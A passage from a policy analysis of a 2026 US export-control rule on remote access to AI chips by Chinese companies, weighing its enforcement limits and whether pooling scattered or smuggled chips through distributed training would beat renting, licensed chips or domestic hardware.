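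Morrison Foerster's summary mentions no minimum connection speed or frequency of exchange, so slow and occasional traffic probably does not rule out a link. But a data center's lawyer could reasonably argue that if any exchange of data linked two facilities, the threshold for a single site would mean very little, because almost every data center is on the internet and customers routinely copy files between providers. The phrase "as a unified whole" is presumably there to prevent this, and the dispute would be about whether it describes the buildings or the customer's job.

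Separate ownership does not clearly prevent the forty sites from counting as linked, because the summary defines linked data centers by how they work together. BIS also says it aims to restrict Chinese companies' access to large amounts of computing power, and that access is the same whether one owner or forty provide it. A court that gave weight to this aim might well treat the sites as linked, but a court that focused on the facilities might not, especially if the customer's software connected them and the owners had no agreement with each other.

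Even the broad reading would be difficult to enforce, because a license requirement depends on what a company knows. A company that owns all forty sites can see from its contracts that the same customer rents space in each. But if each site has a different owner, each owner may know only that it has a Chinese customer with 300 chips, and an exporter selling to one of them would know even less. The rule's due-diligence requirement may lead providers to ask whether a customer is using other sites, but they have no easy way to check the answer.

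The definition will therefore probably work fairly well against a single provider that divides its capacity among several buildings, and poorly against sites with unrelated owners. BIS could improve it by stating whether a customer's own software counts as linking facilities, and by requiring providers to ask about a customer's other rentals. Morrison Foerster identifies the threshold and the way BIS adds up sites as key subjects for public comment. It also advises companies with several sites to consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest. The firm seems concerned that a shared network could bring other customers' chips into the count.

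### Five countries and two deadlines

A second part of the rule requires a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick determined that these countries present a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion. He can add others after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

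Companies headquartered in the United States, or with an ultimate parent there, are exempt from this part if the seller meets certain reporting requirements, but they are still subject to the control on remote access. An American cloud company can therefore import chips into Malaysia without a country-based license, but the seller still needs a license if it knows the chips will provide ByteDance with more than 12 million TPP. Japan is not one of the five countries, so new chips for a rental like Tencent's in Osaka would need a license only because of the customer.

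The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also threatens governments that tolerate evasion with consequences such as import restrictions, new license requirements and a lower status in the US export control system. These could matter more than any penalty on an individual provider, because Malaysia or Thailand can inspect a data center on its own territory far more easily than BIS can.

Data centers that already provided Chinese companies with a significant amount of computing power have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. If they continue without one, they "face future export restrictions". The 90 days apply to existing services, although Johnson's article applies them to pending and ongoing chip sales. Shipments already on their way have a separate 30-day exemption, subject to conditions.

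The threat of future restrictions most deters a provider that wants Nvidia's next generation of chips. A provider that has all the hardware it needs, and expects Chinese customers to keep it fully rented for years, has less to lose. It still has to consider the other penalties for export violations and how its banks would react.

BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, about four weeks before the 90-day deadline. The rule is an interim final rule, so it takes effect before BIS considers the comments, and the agency can revise it later. Johnson reports that Commerce relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to skip the usual notice and comment.

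### Objections and the government's case

The most serious legal objection concerns rentals that began before the rule. Morrison Foerster says the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centers that Chinese companies used remotely. Providers could cite the opinions from 2009 and 2014, as well as guidance from May 2026 in which BIS (2026) said that "bona fide operators" of data centers did not have to stop using their chips if their activities were otherwise consistent with its regulations. Holland & Knight (2026), another law firm, noted that the guidance did not define a bona fide operator.

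If BIS now believes some of those rentals were already illegal, a company could face penalties for a contract its lawyers had reasonably approved. Morrison Foerster also finds the scope of the 90-day provision unclear, including how it interacts with the exemption for recommender systems.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defends the remote access control as "a logical extension of existing controls". It argues that a Chinese company already needs a license to buy the chips in any country, but can gain the same computing power by renting them. This argument is persuasive as policy but less so as an account of the law before November, since BIS itself had distinguished between selling chips and selling computing capacity.

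The January 2026 policy on selling H200-class chips to China already required recipients to screen remote users, as Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) explains. The November rule extends this concern about remote users to data centers worldwide.

Southeast Asian companies have an obvious grievance about the exception for American firms. A Malaysian cloud company needs a license to import chips that an American competitor in Malaysia can import without one, even if neither has a Chinese customer. The government justifies the difference by citing the risk of diversion. The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases are some evidence of that risk in Southeast Asia, but they do not explain why Brazil is on the list. American ownership is also an imperfect safeguard, since prosecutors allege that a co-founder of an American server maker organized the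 largest smuggling scheme so far.

The rule's origins raise doubts about how long it will last. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote it. ("Super intelligence" is now the US government's official term for AI.) The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026), a Reuters story, links the rule to pressure on the Commerce Department after reports that it had ignored smuggling. The government issued the rule just as President Trump left for a meeting with President Xi Jinping, and Reuters notes that Trump often takes or threatens action on technology before such meetings. Beijing may therefore hope to negotiate the rule away, a hope it might not have if Congress had passed the restriction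 as a law.

### The Remote Access Security Act

The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026. The bill would give BIS explicit authority over remote access, but it had not become law by mid-November.

The bill would largely settle whether BIS has the authority for the November rule, which can reasonably be argued either way. A provider challenging the rule could argue that the House saw a need for the bill because BIS lacked the power. BIS could answer that it is controlling the end use of chips, as it has long done for weapons programs, and is not claiming power over cloud services in general.

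Congress could also address data centers inside the United States. The November rule applies to exports, reexports and transfers abroad, so it does not cover an American cloud company that buys chips for a site in Texas. A Chinese customer could apparently rent those chips without triggering the new license requirement, although sanctions and restrictions on military uses would still apply. BIS may worry less about such rentals because American authorities can more easily investigate a domestic provider.

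### What chip location checks could show

The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would address physical smuggling by requiring companies to equip controlled chips with a way to verify their location.

One method uses the speed of light. A trusted computer sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so:

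maximum distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a computer in Singapore gets a reply from a chip within 3 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 300 kilometers away. It could be in the Malaysian state of Johor, but not in Shenzhen. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. A slow reply proves much less about the chip's location, because network traffic can delay replies from nearby chips too.

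Such checks could have helped in the Supermicro case, because the non-working replicas the defendants allegedly used could not have signed anything. They could also help with Megaspeed's missing chips and give BIS a register for choosing sites to inspect at random. A chip that does not respond could be in China, but it could also be broken, switched off or still in a crate, so a missing response is a reason to investigate but not evidence of smuggling.

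Location checks do not show who is using a chip. ByteDance's planned cluster would pass every check because its chips would be in Malaysia, as declared. The checks also do not show whether a site is exchanging updates with other sites, so they would not help BIS decide whether two data centers are linked. The Chip Security Act and the Remote Access Security Act address different problems, so neither could replace the other.

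### BIS's staff and money

BIS has few people to enforce these rules. Grunewald and Fist counted six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia in 2025. Congress gave the whole agency $191 million for that fiscal year, less than a tenth of the value of ByteDance's planned cluster. BIS also uses that money for licensing and for controlling many goods other than AI chips.

The new rule adds to BIS's work. The agency must review applications for chips going to five more countries, decide which existing rentals may continue and investigate providers that do not apply. The exemption for American companies removes some applications but replaces them with reports that also need review.

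BIS relies heavily on private companies to make up for this. A large cloud provider has the contracts, payment records and staff to learn a lot about its customers, and it has a reason to do so because it could lose its supply of Nvidia chips. This should work best for big rentals, where a provider has few customers and each one matters. A small provider with several hundred chips and no plans to buy more has less reason to look closely, and BIS is less likely to visit it.

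### Chips the rule cannot reach

The rule can do very little about chips that are already in China. It formally applies to data centers everywhere, but sending a smuggled chip to China already broke US law, so the new requirement adds little. BIS cannot freely inspect a Chinese data center. The threat of future export restrictions would also do little to deter a dealer who already could not buy the chips lawfully.

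The rule also does not affect chips that Chinese companies bought legally, such as H800s and H20s, or any H200s that the Bureau of Industry and Security licenses for China. A laboratory that owns such chips can use them without a foreign cloud provider. In practice, the rule does not cover Chinese-made chips in Chinese data centers either.

Outside China, the rule depends on identifying a company's headquarters or ultimate parent. This is easy for Tencent but hard for a provider or customer owned through layers of holding companies. The ownership test also refers to a parent company, so a Singaporean firm whose hidden beneficial owner is an individual in China might not clearly meet it. Providers must look for indirect ownership and control, but the rule may not specify what to do about every form they find.

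The most relevant reported case of pooling is one of the hardest for BIS to affect. Moonshot reportedly connected Blackwell servers in two Chinese companies' data centers to train K3. If the report is accurate and the servers were in China, they might have fully met the definition of "linked data centers", but the providers would have had little reason to ask BIS for a license.

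## Whether pooling would beat a restricted buyer's other options

A buyer with twenty small clusters can train a much bigger model by joining them than by using one alone. But pooling undermines the controls only if it also beats what the buyer could otherwise do with the same chips and money. Based on the penalties in published tests, 40,000 pooled H100-equivalents might do the work of about 6,000 to 38,000 in one place, with a middle estimate of about 21,000.

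### A pooled run on twenty sites

Suppose a laboratory controls twenty sites with 2,000 H100-equivalents each. That is about 6% of the median estimate for computing power smuggled into China by the end of 2025. It is also less than a seventh of the roughly 300,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI counted at the largest single data centers of the time. At 40% utilization for 90 days, with no distance penalty, the twenty sites would perform:

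20 × 2,000 × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.4 × (90 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The penalty at this scale is uncertain, so the example uses three cases. All three assume that the chips compute 95% of the time.

In the low case, the run needs no extra computation. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* supports this for smaller models and eight learners, and reports that the method did not hinder later stages of training.

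The middle case applies Epoch AI's factor of 1.5 for each eightfold increase in sites. For twenty sites, that gives:

1.5^(log 20 ÷ log 8) ≈ 1.8

The high case uses a factor of six, which the same reasoning gives for 10,000 sites. Six is much too high for the training method alone, but the excess allows for mismatched chips, long outages and an inexperienced team's mistakes.

| | Useful FLOP in 90 days | Compared with one site | Compared with 20,000 rented H100s |
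|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, low penalty | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 19 times | 1.9 times |
| Pooled, middle penalty | 6.5 × 10²⁵ | 11 times | 1.1 times |
| Pooled, high penalty | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 3 times | 0.3 times |
| One site alone | 6.2 × 10²⁴ | 1 | 0.1 times |
| One rented cluster | 6.2 × 10²⁵ | 10 times | 1 |

Pooling therefore beats one site in every case, but it beats the rented cluster only if distance reduces computing power by less than half. Even the high case would provide more computation than Kimi K3's training is estimated to have used, while the low case would provide less than a quarter of what Grok 4's training used.

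Each additional site also adds less than the one before. In the middle case, ten sites would provide 57% of the computation that twenty would, and the twentieth site would add less than half of what its chips could do alone. The laboratory might do better to pool its ten best sites and use the others for separate work.

### What each option would cost

The table sets pooling against the alternatives. The figures are rough, and the costs leave out buildings and staff.

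| Option | Useful FLOP in 90 days | Cost | Time to prepare | Legal exposure | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool the twenty sites | 2 × 10²⁵ to 1.2 × 10²⁶ | About $90 million | Weeks or months of testing | Low inside China | A failure need stop only one site |
| Move the chips to one building | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | About $90 million, plus the move | Probably months | Low inside China | A power cut stops everything |
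| Rent 20,000 H100s abroad | 6.2 × 10²⁵ | About $86 million | Short, if a site has space | US license now required | Provider may have to end the service |
| Use 10,000 approved H200s | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | Purchase price, plus a 25% charge | Depends on Beijing | Low, within the license terms | Good |
| Use Chinese-made chips | Depends on the chip | Unclear | Depends on supply | Low inside China | Less mature software |
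| Use the sites separately | 6.2 × 10²⁴ at each site | About $90 million | None | Low inside China | Sites fail independently |
| Train on a stronger model's outputs | Needs very little | Perhaps $250,000 for the text | Weeks | Breach of contract, possible sanctions | Model's owner can cut off access |

In the middle case, pooling 40,000 H100s would cost about as much as renting 20,000 and yield about the same amount of useful computation. The pooled chips would fill 5,000 servers, which would cost $1.35 billion at $270,000 each. Spread over four years of use, that is about $83 million for a 90-day run. The servers would draw roughly 50 megawatts. Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026) gives a price of about 5 US cents per kilowatt-hour for green electricity in Inner Mongolia. At that price, electricity would add about $5 million. Renting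 20,000 H100s for 90 days would cost about $86 million at $2 per chip-hour, the price DeepSeek assumed when it estimated the cost of V3.

A buyer that trains on chips it already owns gives up the rent they could earn. The disputed filings about Moonshot's servers in Qingyang imply that rents in China are several times the American rate. Even at $4 per chip-hour, 40,000 H100s would earn about $350 million in 90 days, four times the cost of the foreign cluster. On these numbers, a purely commercial owner should rent out its scattered chips at home and train on a big cluster abroad, as long as it can do so legally.

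### Moving the chips into one building

The strongest alternative to pooling may be to truck the chips to one building. A training run that takes 90 days in one building would take about 95 days across pooled sites in the low-penalty case and 170 in the middle case. In the low-penalty case, moving the chips is hardly worth the trouble. In the middle case, a laboratory that could move them in less than 80 days would finish sooner, and it would keep the advantage for every later run.

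Resale inside China is legal, so a buyer can consolidate its chips fairly openly. The buyer then needs a hall with 50 megawatts of power, enough cooling and a network for 40,000 chips. Suitable sites exist in China. Xinhua reports that 20 of the country's 30 leading private computing companies had set up in Inner Mongolia by mid-2026, partly because outside air can cool the equipment for nearly ten months of the year. A laboratory without such a site might wait much longer than 80 days for one, and pooling would let it start training in the meantime.

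Scattering pooled chips across sites makes a training run more reliable only by protecting it against events that affect a whole site, such as a fire or a long power cut. Decoupled learners reduce the time lost to interruptions, of which 40,000 chips would have about 19 a day at Llama 3's failure rate, but a laboratory can run twenty decoupled learners in one building just as well. Google's team gives a rule of thumb that a run with several decoupled learners wastes about as little time as a single cluster the size of one learner.

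### Renting after the November rule

For most of 2026, renting one large cluster abroad was probably the best option for a Chinese laboratory with enough money. If the cluster had 20,000 Blackwells instead of H100s, it would provide about 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, more than the twenty sites would provide even if pooling them carried no penalty.

Since November 19, a seller has needed a license to supply chips for such a rental. Twenty thousand H100s are about 26 times the rule's threshold. Splitting the rental among sites of 2,000 chips would not avoid the requirement, because each site would still have more than twice the threshold. The Bureau of Industry and Security can approve applications, but a leading Chinese laboratory seeking to train a large model is close to the case the agency had in mind.

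If BIS refuses most licenses, the rule will make pooling more attractive without making it more efficient. A laboratory that can no longer rent abroad has to compare pooling with its options inside China.

### Approved and Chinese-made chips

Licensed H200s would avoid most of the legal risk, and each has about the same processing power as an H100. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and several large internet companies had recently obtained about 10,000 H200s each. A single cluster of 10,000 H200s could perform 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, more than twice the estimate for Kimi K3 and about half the middle case for pooling.

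The main limit on these chips is currently Chinese policy. AsiaOne reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. If that figure is right, the stock is almost as large as the median estimate for everything smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of this generation to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. On November 17, Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said that the company was no longer shipping them there and had no current plans to resume, but did not explain why. A buyer who planned around these chips could therefore lose the supply within weeks.

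Even approved chips can be split between locations. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that each company is thought to be allowed up to 100,000 H200s, but that most must stay outside mainland China. In one place, 100,000 H200s would provide about 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, two and a half times what the twenty sites could provide without a penalty.

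Chinese-made chips are slower, but a buyer can combine many of them without a foreign supplier. In July 2026 the state-backed company Sugon announced that it had completed a cluster of 100,000 domestic accelerators, according to China Daily's *National computing grid to become 'public utility'* (2026). To match the middle case for pooling, each accelerator would need to do only about a fifth of the work of an H100. Whether the cluster can match it depends as much on the speed of each chip and the quality of the software as on the number of chips. Still, a cluster this size makes it harder to assume that a Chinese laboratory can train only on scattered Nvidia chips.

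China's total capacity is also growing quickly, rising from 1,882 to 2,185 exaflops (quintillion operations per second) between the end of March and June 2026, according to China Daily and Xinhua. If the figures refer to 16-bit operations, the increase equals about 300,000 H100s, or more than seven times the computing power of the twenty sites. These totals probably include many older and slower chips. Even so, a buyer that spends a year organizing twenty owners may find it could have bought newer hardware instead.

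### Separate work and other models' outputs

The twenty sites lose no capacity to distance if they work on separate tasks. Each can serve its own users, run experiments, generate attempts for reinforcement learning or train a model the size of V3. In the middle case, pooling the sites to train one larger model loses almost half of their capacity. That could be worthwhile for a laboratory whose reputation depends on its best model, but it would be harder to justify for one with a waiting list of paying customers, as Moonshot had after releasing K3.

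Distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, can also save computing power. Kryś and colleagues list it with decentralized training among the ways advanced capabilities could spread. Training a model like V3 on 10 billion tokens of another model's answers takes about 2.2 × 10²¹ FLOP (6 × (37 × 10⁹) × 10¹⁰), which one of the twenty sites could do in less than an hour. At an assumed price of $25 per million tokens, the answers would cost $250,000.

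Distillation can't replace a large training run, because the laboratory still needs a capable model to start from, and training that model on a stronger model's answers is unlikely to make it much better than the stronger model. But distillation makes a bigger run less valuable to a laboratory that is content to stay a few months behind. Its risks are political as much as legal, as the White House's unproven accusation against Moonshot shows.

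### Who would have to cooperate

The worked example assumes that one laboratory controls all twenty sites. Kryś and colleagues call this "distributed training", and use "decentralised training" for runs in which many owners contribute chips without a central coordinator. Training on smuggled chips would probably require an arrangement between the two, with many owners but one laboratory in charge.

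A dishonest site owner could copy that laboratory's model and any training data held at the site. Many Chinese developers publish their models anyway, but they may not want a competitor to get one several months early or to learn how they prepare their data. The laboratory would also have to either trust the sites' work or check it, as Covenant-72B's organizers did.

Epoch AI considers trust and coordination solvable problems and does not expect them to prevent large runs over the internet. That seems right as a matter of engineering, but owners of smuggled chips have worries that software cannot fix. They might end up on an American blacklist if their role became public, and they might prefer to sell their chips if prices rose partway through the run.

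An ordinary rental contract can deal with some of this. Moonshot reportedly trained K3 on servers in two other companies' data centers, so a laboratory can evidently persuade a couple of owners to rent to it. With twenty owners, it would have to agree on prices, access and repairs with each, and any one could leave. It would also be hard to keep so many companies from learning what the others were paid.

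The Chinese government could impose cooperation more easily than a company, and it is already building some of what it would need. The industry ministry says it now monitors computing power in a coordinated way nationwide, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026). Xinhua describes a national platform that is connecting computing services in 31 provincial-level regions and has more than 200 providers.

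Most of this is still closer to a catalog and a marketplace than to one large computer. Gao Wen, the director of Peng Cheng Laboratory, told a conference in July 2026 that a real-time database covered about 70% of China's computing resources. Gao expected the network to start coordinating tasks among selected participants over the next five years, at first within companies or between cooperating firms. Moving work freely between providers could take one or two decades. A single training run would not require all of this, but the timetable suggests that the government cannot yet direct chips across the country at will. It is unclear how many owners of smuggled chips have listed them.

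The connections between sites are more developed. State-owned China Telecom trained a 175-billion-parameter model on 1,024 GPUs linked by 120 kilometers of installed fiber, at more than 95% of the efficiency of a single site, according to MEA Tech Watch's *China Telecom Deploys 800G/λ and C+L Technologies to Power Distributed Training*. The company used very fast optical links rather than a low-communication training method.

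The claims for longer distances are less convincing. Gizmodo (2025) relays a report in the state-run *Science and Technology Daily* that a network linking 40 cities lets distant computing centers work together at 98% of the efficiency of one, a figure that comes from the project's director. Tom's Hardware describes a 40-city network of the same length as a research platform with channels of 100 gigabits per second. Chinese outlets reportedly said that the 72 terabytes sent in a test would have taken nearly two years over the public internet, but that assumes a connection of only about 9 megabits per second. The network could probably carry low-communication training between sites of 2,000 chips, but neither account describes it training a large model.

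A state that could make twenty owners work together would also have easier ways to get computing power. The H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong outnumber the chips at the twenty sites fifteen to one, and Beijing could let them in without requiring any owner to disclose secrets. Pooling smuggled chips makes more sense for a government that has lost access to legal ones, or for a company that cannot influence import policy.

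### Joining a site in China to one abroad

Low-communication training can cross borders, as INTELLECT-1 did, but the benefit depends on the clusters' relative sizes. If a laboratory with 20,000 chips in Malaysia added 2,000 in China, and the chips computed 95% of the time, the two sites would do the work of about 20,900 chips, a gain of less than 5%. Two clusters of 10,000 would do the work of up to 19,000, nearly twice as much as either one alone.

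The second case could arise with licensed chips. A company that had brought 10,000 H200s into the mainland and had to keep the rest of its allowance outside would own identical hardware in both places. It would not need anyone else's cooperation, but it would have to comply with its licenses.

Chinese data law could be another reason to train this way. Kryś and colleagues point out that participants can train on private data without sending it to another jurisdiction. The site in China could use Chinese customers' data while the foreign site used public text, and only changes to the model would cross the border. Regulators might still object, because models sometimes memorize parts of their training data.

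American rules would make a foreign rental harder to include in the pool. Morrison Foerster notes that the November rule removed the export classification that the AI Diffusion Rule had created for model weights. But the foreign site would still need a license if it provided enough computing power to a Chinese company, and BIS might treat the two sites as linked data centers. The foreign provider would also see large transfers to China throughout the training run. A laboratory with one big cluster abroad and a small one at home would find it simpler to pretrain the model abroad and bring it home for the later stages.

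### Whether pooling weakens the controls

Kryś and colleagues argue that export controls will stay relevant because pooling creates no new chips. In the worked example, the buyer still has 40,000 chips, and pooling reduces their combined output. Kryś and colleagues also expect the largest developers to adopt any useful new method quickly. American companies could then apply it to far more chips, so pooling would do little to close the gap that the controls are meant to preserve.

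Pooling could even make it more worthwhile to stop each smuggled chip, because small shipments that would otherwise hardly affect the buyer's largest training run would contribute to it. Suppose enforcement kept the buyer from getting ten of its twenty clusters. Its largest possible run would stay at 6.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP if it could train only at single sites, but would fall by about 43% in the middle case if it could pool everything.

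Others worry more about being able to see what developers are doing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that export controls depend on abilities they do not provide, such as checking who uses a chip after its sale and preventing buyers from combining weaker chips. Epoch AI warns that decentralized projects limit which models a government can regulate if enforcement relies on training happening in large data centers. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, finds that large distributed runs look feasible but cost more than runs in one place.

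Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the governance of computing power, consider fears about decentralized training overstated, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. Only about a dozen companies own data centers that could provide enough computing power for a leading model, even across several sites. Governments can track those companies' chip purchases, and cloud providers know who rents large amounts of computing power. Transformer adds that companies still want giant data centers, which suggests that training across distant sites has substantial drawbacks, but it warns that a shift toward reinforcement learning could change this.

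These arguments are stronger for American companies than for restricted buyers. Purchase records are of little use once smugglers have diverted the chips, and a Chinese laboratory might pool because it has no giant data center to use. The article also expects fiber construction to reveal a secret network, but Chinese state carriers have already laid a lot of fiber, and BIS could not stop them from laying more. The point about concentrated ownership may still apply, though, since few companies anywhere could assemble twenty sites with 2,000 advanced chips each.

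The two sides disagree more about rules that depend on the size of a cluster than about limits on the supply of chips. Exporting H100s to China requires a license whether the buyer wants eight or 20,000, and pooling does not change that. The November rule is more vulnerable to pooling because it applies only above a threshold.

Kryś and colleagues suggest that export controls could focus more on memory speed and on the networking equipment inside servers, which every site needs however it connects to the others. This would bring back something like the 2022 link-speed limit, which did not stop DeepSeek from training V3. A new version would have to be considerably stricter to make much difference.
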